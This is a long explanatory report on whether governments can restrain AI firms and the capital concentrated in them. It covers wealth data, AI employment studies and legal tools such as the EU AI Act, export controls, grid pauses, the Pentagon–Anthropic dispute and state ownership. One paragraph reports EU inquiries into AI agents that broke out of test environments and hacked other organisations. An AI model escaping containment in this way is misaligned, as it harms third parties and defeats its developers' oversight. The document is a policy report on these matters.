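# Can governments restrain markets transformed by AI, and would democracies do it?

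## What does it mean for a government to restrain capital?

A government restrains capital when it uses law, taxation or public ownership to limit what the owners of income-producing assets may do with them, or how much of the income they keep. Every modern state does some of this. Food inspectors close dirty restaurants, competition authorities block mergers, and tax offices collect part of company profits. Advanced AI has reopened an old dispute about how far this power extends, because some economists and many people in the AI industry expect machines to take over much of today's paid work. If they are right, income and bargaining power could pass from workers to whoever owns the AI systems, the chips and the data centres. Governments would then have to deal with much richer owners, and might have less money to do so.

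### The terms

LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, defines "transformative AI" by its effect rather than its design, as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A chatbot that only helps an office write letters faster does not qualify. LawAI assumes a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years. At the lower end of this definition, AI changes the economy about as much as steam and factories did, and people move into new kinds of work, as farmhands once moved into mills. At the upper end, AI does nearly all paid work, and accountants and lorry drivers alike face a cheaper substitute and have no obvious new work to move into.

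Capital means assets that yield income, such as a bakery's ovens and shop, company shares, a flat let to a tenant, a data centre or a trained AI model. By extension, the word also covers the people and firms that own such assets, as when newspapers report that capital is leaving a country. Market actors are all those who act for profit, including the baker, the bank that lent the money for the ovens and the investor who holds shares in the flour mill. They need not be rich or ill-intentioned. If a new rule makes bread unprofitable, the baker will bake less of it.

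Suppose a bakery has $100,000 left each year after paying for flour and electricity, and $60,000 of this goes to the staff and $40,000 to the owner and the bank. Its labour share is 60%. A country's labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. If the bakery's owner buys a machine that replaces half the staff and sales hold up, the labour share falls, even though the bakery may be earning more than ever. In the same way, a country's labour share can shrink while its economy booms.

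State capacity is a government's practical ability to learn what firms do, make rules and enforce them. A country with a strict hygiene law but only two inspectors for ten thousand kitchens lacks the capacity to enforce it. Accountability means that citizens can find out what their rulers do and can punish or remove them for it. If a mayor leases the market square to his brother-in-law for very little, citizens need both a newspaper to publish the contract and an election to remove him.

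### Can it, would it, and for whom?

People who ask whether governments can control AI companies are often asking three questions at once. The first is whether a state has the legal powers, staff and reach to make a firm do what it would rather not. The second is whether politicians would use that power. They may choose not to because they fear losing donors or investment, or because their voters have other worries. The third is whose interests the state would serve, since a state that is able and willing to restrain firms may still act for someone other than its citizens.

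China shows that a government can be able and willing to restrain capital without being accountable to the public. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Few governments have shown so plainly that they can and will restrain their largest technology firms. Some of what the regulators did may well have served consumers, but Chinese voters could not have removed the officials responsible if they had sided with the companies instead or used the same powers to enrich themselves.

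The United States is closer to the opposite case, at least on the reading of Thomas Piketty, a French economist who studies the history of wealth. Congress can raise taxes on large fortunes if it has the votes, within limits that the courts set. In an email that The Spokesman-Review printed in *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, Piketty blames the present concentration of American wealth on policy and sees "nothing natural about this". He adds that politics can reverse quickly. On that view, the government is able to restrain capital but lacks the will to do it. In a small democracy that relies on a foreign AI provider, voters and the government might both want a rule but lack the power to impose it, because the provider has no office in the country and can switch off the service.

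The answers can also affect each other over time. In *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Stephanie Bell, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and the economist Anton Korinek describe a loop. High inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. These weaken democracy, which makes it less able to reduce inequality. Bell and Korinek argue that a shock such as the mass displacement of workers could speed up the loop. They present this as a danger that policy can still avert, not as a forecast. If they are right, a government that waits until the problem is undeniable may have lost some of the will and the means to act.

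### Why AI raises the question

Most working-age people in rich countries live on wages, their own or those of someone in the household. Their governments also rely heavily on taxing wages. Taxes on employment brought in just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to the journalist Chris Dorrell in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can). Figures that high presumably include all personal income tax, some of which falls on dividends and capital gains, so the share from wages alone is probably somewhat lower. If AI replaced a large part of human work, households would lose income, and governments would lose revenue just as more people needed public support, unless they found a way to tax whatever replaced the wages. Some writers add that citizens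 also get part of their political leverage from their work.

Economists disagree about whether wages would fall. Korinek and Donghyun Suh, of the Bank of Korea, built a model in which, by Dorrell's summary, the outcome depends on two things. The first is whether there is a limit to how complex the tasks people can do are. If there is one, and AI reaches it, wages collapse. If AI never catches up, people always have harder tasks to move on to, and wages can rise forever. The second is how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Investment in new productive assets creates demand for workers in the tasks machines have not yet taken, so wages hold up as long as it keeps pace with automation. When automation runs ahead, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages can collapse well before machines do everything.

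Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, doubts that societies would let automation go that far. People may prefer a human teacher or psychologist, and may feel obliged to keep humans in charge of medicine and politics. He accepts that these preferences could shift as AI improves. It is also far from clear that the jobs they protect could employ a whole workforce.

Three economists at the International Monetary Fund, Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, used data on British households to model who would gain from AI adoption. The highest earners drew the smallest share of their income from wages and held the most wealth, and AI was more likely to complement their jobs than to replace them. In that model, a well-paid professional who owns shares gains through both work and investments, while a clerk without savings who loses a job has no investment income to offset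 the lost wages.

### The scale in 2026

Ownership in the United States is already lopsided. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household net worth (what households own minus what they owe) in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. The bottom half held 2.3%. In 1990, the richest 1% held 22.5%, according to The Spokesman-Review.

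Who would collect the income from AI depends more on who owns shares in companies than on who holds total wealth, which includes people's homes. According to Beren, the top 1% owned about 51% of all equities and mutual funds. The St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026) shows that their share of all financial assets, a broader category that includes assets such as bank deposits, reached 36.5% in the same quarter, up from 35.1% a year earlier.

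The richest 0.1% are pulling away from the rest of the top 1%. Their wealth rose from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to nearly $28 trillion in mid-2026. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes this mainly to a stock market driven up by AI and technology companies. The data cannot show how much of the gain came from AI shares because the Federal Reserve assumes that every wealth group holds the same mix of stocks, as University of Chicago economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov. Zwick also suspects that the split reflects the particular shocks of these years more than a deep change in the economy.

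The money going into AI is harder to put in one number, but borrowing gives some idea. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, five times the 2023 total, according to a Federal Reserve report cited in the Arab News column *The long road to a post-AI world*.

Whether anyone should reduce concentration on this scale is a separate question. The Straits Times article *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind* reports the view of Lane Kenworthy, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, who argues that governments would do more for living standards and democracy by pursuing them directly than by trying to narrow the wealth gap. His argument is weaker if the worry is about power, because owners who can block policies can also block those that pursue these goals directly.

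### The case against urgency

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The effect on the labour market as of 2026 is much smaller. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. The November 2025 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

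An August 2026 revision of the Stanford study puts the employment gap for young workers at 19%, and finds little or no difference in overall employment between the most and least exposed jobs, as The Indian Express reports in *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest, so it fell by 19% in the exposed jobs relative to the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

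The researchers call the pattern descriptive, not causal. The gap narrows when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and national surveys show smaller differences than the ADP sample, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom in *Stanford* (2026). But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher borrowing costs are unlikely to explain all of it.

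In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's household survey and found no jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026. This held whether they compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the finding. The two studies can both be right, since a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

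A study of 41 countries by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote *Canaries*, and Bouke Klein Teeselink also found a shift between generations. At companies that adopted AI, senior positions grew by 6.7% over five years and junior ones shrank by 3%, while total hiring rose, Kishan (2026) reports in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*. This is bad for people starting their careers, but it does not yet threaten the total wages that households and treasuries depend on.

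Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI's effects should be slow. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and people and firms adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a model that advances quickly in the laboratory may take decades to change the economy. In the meantime, they expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work directing AI systems. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal, and they would rather see governments reduce uncertainty and make society resilient. They held to this in 2026 in *Do AI Risks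 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Institute.

If they are right about the pace, legislatures and regulators have time to learn, and their ability to restrain AI firms may grow along with the firms. They still name inequality as a likely result, as with earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and they decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. Critics focus on that last point. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. He thinks it will, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings. Nobody has shown that this works for every kind of job. If it does, slow adoption would give governments more years to prepare, but the income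 would still go to the owners unless the rules had changed by then.

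## What powers do governments already hold over AI companies?

If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments have years to write new rules, and they can already use many existing ones. Authorities in the United States and Europe can question AI developers, fine them, sue them, restrict their access to chips and electricity, stop buying from them and, under some conditions, become their shareholders. Legislators wrote many of the laws that grant these powers for other purposes, such as securing steel production in the Korean War or controlling the oil trusts of the 1890s.

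Formal power is what the law entitles an official to decide, and effective power is what the official can bring about. A regulator who may fine a company but needs ten years to do it has plenty of formal power but little effective power. If a company changes its plans just because a minister mentions a law, the minister has a great deal of effective power and may never need to go to court.

### Promises

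The mildest tool governments have is an agreement that companies can ignore. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four layers of control the companies promised. Technical controls would monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the controls work, an outside auditor would check again, and an independent board committee would oversee all three layers.

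Trump called the safety accord he signed with six AI companies morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

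Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January too. This timetable came after two months of work on the accord, and the White House announced no penalty for missing it. The dates still have some value, because journalists and investors can see when a company misses one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has also long treated broken public promises to consumers as deception, which might give the accord a little indirect legal force.

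### Fines and access to the European market

The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

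For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. The effect of that fine depends on how much the company spends. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money on computers and energy, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. If a developer with €40 billion in turnover invested the same amount in data centres and research each year, the maximum fine would equal eleven days of investment. If it invested twice as much, the fine would equal five and a half days. Such a company could treat the fine as a cost of doing business if it expected to gain more by breaking the rule.

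The €15 million alternative matters for small companies because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with annual revenue below €500 million. For a company with revenue of €100 million, it is 15% of a year's revenue. At least on paper, the fine is more severe for a start-up than for a giant. Losing European customers altogether is a more serious threat to the giants than the fine.

In March 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority used general data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. A fine might not have brought about those changes in years. But OpenAI could make them cheaply, and it might have stayed out of Italy if they had cost much more.

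The Commission has so far used its new powers to request information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. In the other, the Commission asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data how they complied with copyright law. As Mondaq explains, a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

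In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Act's exemption for research complicates the case, because the agents escaped during internal testing. The Commission would have to show that the companies had failed to assess the risks of that testing properly.

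*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the European Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help officials who face a company with many lawyers, but a fine for something a company did in 2026 could arrive in 2036, when the model in question will be long out of use.

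The Act sets harsher penalties for the practices it bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the company with €40 billion in turnover, 7% would be €2.8 billion. Victims can also enforce the ban directly in court, without waiting for an official to act.

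### Audits and liability

American states have written their own laws for AI developers, with much smaller fines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits.

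A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $3 million in about forty minutes. These laws mainly give a state information, the part of state capacity that governments most lack when they deal with AI developers. An official who learns of an incident within three days can warn others or call for new rules. Courts can also measure a company's conduct against its published safety plans. All this holds only as long as federal law does not override the state laws, which is still in dispute.

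Liability law can cost a company far more than these penalties. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about as much as the largest AI Act fine for a company with €40 billion in turnover. The authors sued under copyright law and needed neither a regulator nor an AI law. In other kinds of cases, California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, prevents a company that develops or uses an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

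Courts can compensate people only for harms that the law recognises. An author can sue over a copied book, and a family can sue over a dangerous product, but a bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with cheaper software generally has no claim against the company that made it. Liability may therefore make AI safer or reduce copyright infringement without addressing the shift of income from workers to owners.

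### Competition law

Under the Sherman Act of 1890, American courts can stop a company from using illegal means to gain or keep a monopoly. Judges can cancel contracts, order a company to share data with its rivals or make it sell part of its business. European competition authorities have similar powers.

The US Department of Justice sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. A year later he ordered Google to give up exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app, and to share some of its search data with competitors. Google kept all its main businesses. Mehta refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

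In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta, asking the court to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency in November 2025 because it had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly, given how much time people now spend on TikTok and YouTube. As in the previous case, the market changed during the litigation, and the defendant benefited. AI markets may well change faster than social media did.

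Competition law also has a limit that quicker courts would not remove. It bars companies from excluding rivals unfairly, but not from growing rich by selling a better product. If five AI developers competed hard and all sold software that replaced accountants, a competition authority would probably have no complaint. Clients would pay less, but the accountants would still need other work.

### Chips and electricity

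AI developers need physical inputs such as chips, and governments can often cut off the supply within days. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Department of Commerce require licences to export sensitive technology. Since October 2022, the department has used this power to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

In April 2025 the department extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. That summer the Trump administration said it would allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Few regulators can impose a cost that large in a week or reverse it so easily. But export controls restrict where Nvidia sells its chips, not how its American customers use them at home.

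Texas tried a different point of control, access to the power grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended approvals the same day to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits.

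The Texas governor ordered a pause on environmental permits for data centers by letter, and it lasted about eight weeks. Campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. To enforce the pause, the agency had to suspend those permits, shut down the automated filing system that was approving them and make companies apply on paper.

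The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, almost a month before ERCOT's full findings were due. One went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, as Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports. The grid pause appears to have lasted longer. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, and regulators planned to discuss the audit on 17 December.

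It is hard to tell how much the pause restrained anyone, because many of the projects that Texas stopped would probably never have gone ahead. By August ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects with combined requests of 474 gigawatts, on a grid whose record demand is a little over 90. In September ERCOT put only 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and left 373 others out of its first study. The audit did at least give the state better information, since ERCOT received replies from 93% of the 465 projects it questioned.

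### Contracts and emergency orders

A government can also take its business elsewhere when it is a company's customer. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested how far this power goes in a dispute with Anthropic. The department had used the company's Claude models since March 2025 under a special usage policy, but later insisted on using them for all lawful purposes. According to a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

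On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to comply. Otherwise it could lose its contract, and the department might label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused, and on 4 March Hegseth labeled it a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The label barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

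Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, finding that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law is meant to cover, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the legal test was the company's conduct, whatever its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

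Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

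The department has used this power in full but did not get what it asked for. It can remove Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but the rest of the federal government and all private customers may still buy Claude. A company that depends on the military for most of its income might have given in, but one with many other customers can refuse. The episode also shows that officials can use procurement against a company that restrains itself, which gives some people a reason to want limits on the power.

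The Defense Production Act would go further, because it lets the president give orders. Congress passed it in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers', and Title VII lets the government demand information. Presidents have used the act for medical supplies and baby formula, and to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

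In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the milder part of the Defense Production Act, the power to collect information, requiring AI companies to report on their training and testing of powerful models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the start of that reporting. Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

Whether Title I could have compelled Anthropic to comply depends on what the government ordered. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who distinguishes two possible orders. The government might demand the existing model without the contractual limits on its use. It could argue that it was only buying a product Anthropic already sold, and Anthropic could reply that a model on those terms was a different product.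 Or the government might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions, which Rozenshtein considers more extreme. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

The act also needs regular renewal, and the extension in force at the time of the threat ran only through September 2026. Some critics want the act narrowed. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

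### Shares and vetoes

A government that owns part of a company can receive some of its profits, and sometimes gets a say in its decisions. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company as grants. It took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Treasury gains if Intel prospers, but the stake gives officials no formal means to run the company.

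When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government made a "golden share" a condition of approval. Such a share carries special veto rights and need not pay a dividend. The president can use this one to stop US Steel from closing certain plants, moving production abroad or relocating its headquarters. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the administration brought up the golden share.

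In both deals the company wanted something the government could withhold. Intel needed its grant money, and Nippon Steel needed permission for a foreign takeover. The US government has less to withhold from an American AI developer with willing private investors, though it might use permits, contracts and chip export licences as leverage. When TIME asked Trump whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". CoinGape reports that OpenAI had already discussed offering the government a 5% stake, while a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

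Full nationalisation would give the state all of a company's profits and control over its decisions. In the United States it would almost certainly require an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even in wartime. The Constitution also requires fair compensation. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in late 2026, and buying it at that price would cost more than a quarter of annual federal revenue, although the government would own a company worth that much if the valuation proved right.

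### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Speed | Reversible? | Who can block it | Use on AI companies by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in a day, first deadlines after three months | Yes, companies can leave | Any signatory, for itself | Six companies signed; no penalties |
| EU AI Act | Weeks for questions, up to ten years for fines | Yes | EU courts | Questions; formal proceedings planned |
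| State AI laws | Days to weeks for incident reports | Yes | Courts, Congress | California's in force; New York's starts in 2027 |
| Liability suits | Often years | Rarely, once a company has paid | Judges, juries | $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic |
| Competition law | About five years per case | Contract bans yes, break-ups hardly | Judges | Google lost and kept Chrome; Meta won |
| Chip export controls | Days | Yes, as in 2025 | Congress, courts | Yes, on Nvidia |
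| Grid and permit pauses | Hours to days | Yes | Courts, state legislature | Yes, on data centres in Texas |
| Exclusion from contracts | Weeks | Yes | Courts | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act | Probably days to weeks | Yes | Courts; Congress by not renewing | Reporting duty until 2025; compulsion only threatened |
| Minority stake | Weeks to months | Yes, by selling | The company | Intel only, among chipmakers and AI developers named here |
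| Golden share | Length of a merger review | By agreement | The company or its buyer | No |
| Full nationalisation | Probably a year or more | Slowly, by selling | Congress, courts | No |

The powers that work quickly mostly belong to presidents and governors, who control something the companies need. These powers are also imprecise. Cutting off electricity, for example, can stop a data centre but cannot make a model safer or raise anyone's wages. Enforcing rules that specify how a company must behave takes years, because it depends on investigations and courts. Few of the powers in the table would let a government change an AI developer's conduct both quickly and precisely. The Defense Production Act might come closest, but no court has tested it for that purpose.

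### The argument over nationalisation

This gap helps explain why people who agree on little else have begun to talk about public ownership. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the large AI companies' stock, and Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he liked the idea but not the percentage.

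Some want the state to take over AI companies completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a democracy cannot leave to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. If he is right about the danger, fining companies 3% of turnover for misuse is not enough, since no society would let a private company hold nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker for everyday uses, because millions of people use the same models to write letters and check code, and a ministry would have to run that business too.

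According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who heads the defence software company Palantir, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want the state involved so that it will take over their legal liabilities and stabilise their finances. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have asked for federal rules and oversight, but neither has called for nationalisation. Karp has his own stake in how governments buy AI, because Palantir sells them software. Still, a company facing large lawsuits might welcome the state as a co-owner, because judges and politicians could hesitate to ruin a business partly owned by taxpayers.

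Objections also come from people who want less state power. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticizes Republicans who accused Democrats of socialism for years and now applaud government stakes in private companies. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't show whether the stakes are a good idea.

Kalash takes a middle position in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, arguing that governments are already drifting towards partial ownership through subsidies, contracts and shares. He would accept small stakes without control, held by a separate public fund, with strict barriers between the fund and the regulators. Otherwise the state would be shareholder, customer and regulator of the same company, and the larger its stake, the more it would lose from rules that lowered the company's value. If a safety rule lowered the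 value of a $1.4 trillion company by a tenth, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $7 billion, and one with half of them would lose $70 billion.

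## What prevents governments from using those powers?

A government that owns no part of an AI company avoids this conflict of interest, but it can fail to restrain the company even when ministers, judges and voters all want restraint. Officials may learn too little, or too late. They may depend on the company for their own computers, or another level of government may hold the power they need. The company may also be able to move the income they want to tax.

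### What only the company knows

An AI developer knows how it trained a model, how the model behaved in internal tests and what its engineers will try next, while outsiders know what the company publishes, what the law makes it report and what they notice once the public uses the model. Even which companies a law covers can depend on the companies' own records. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Training at that scale would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month. Officials can estimate the number of operations from a data centre's chips and electricity use, but only the developer can count them directly.

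A regulator can demand records and still lack the staff to understand them. The US Federal Aviation Administration had the formal power to refuse certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but it dealt with this problem by letting Boeing employees do much of the safety certification. Boeing made the plane's new flight-control software more powerful during development and did not fully inform the officials who assessed it. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

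Expertise is also much easier to destroy than to build, as the law professor Sitaraman (2025) argues in *The Secular Decline of the American State*. A government can dismiss its specialists in a day but cannot quickly hire people with decades of experience. In January 2025, for example, the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American phone networks. Pay makes rebuilding harder, since the standard federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. Sitaraman thinks American state capacity has been falling under both parties since about 1970. He admits that the starting date is arbitrary. A different one might show a less steady decline, but that would not weaken his point about expertise.

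Lawmakers can narrow the gap by making companies disclose more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is reworking the bill to add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Governments also need measurements that do not come from the company. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road.

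### Rules that arrive after the product

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers, were due to apply two years later. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

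When the Act entered into force, OpenAI's main model was GPT-4o. The company released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in preview a month later and GPT-5 in August 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how the model's hacking abilities led even Trump administration officials to take AI's security risks more seriously. All this happened before the original deadline for the high-risk duties. If a model generation lasts about eighteen months, a common rough figure, the sixteen-month postponement alone sets regulators back nearly one generation.

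Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were also not ready. Engineers from the industry sit on the committees that write these standards, because few other people know enough, so the regulators' shortage of expertise also slows the writing of standards.

Rules that are slow to pass can still work. A ban on rejecting job applicants because of their race applies to whatever software an employer uses in 2028. Rules that describe the technology become outdated sooner. If a law covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computing, the law will not cover the new model until legislators lower the threshold.

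### Regulating a supplier

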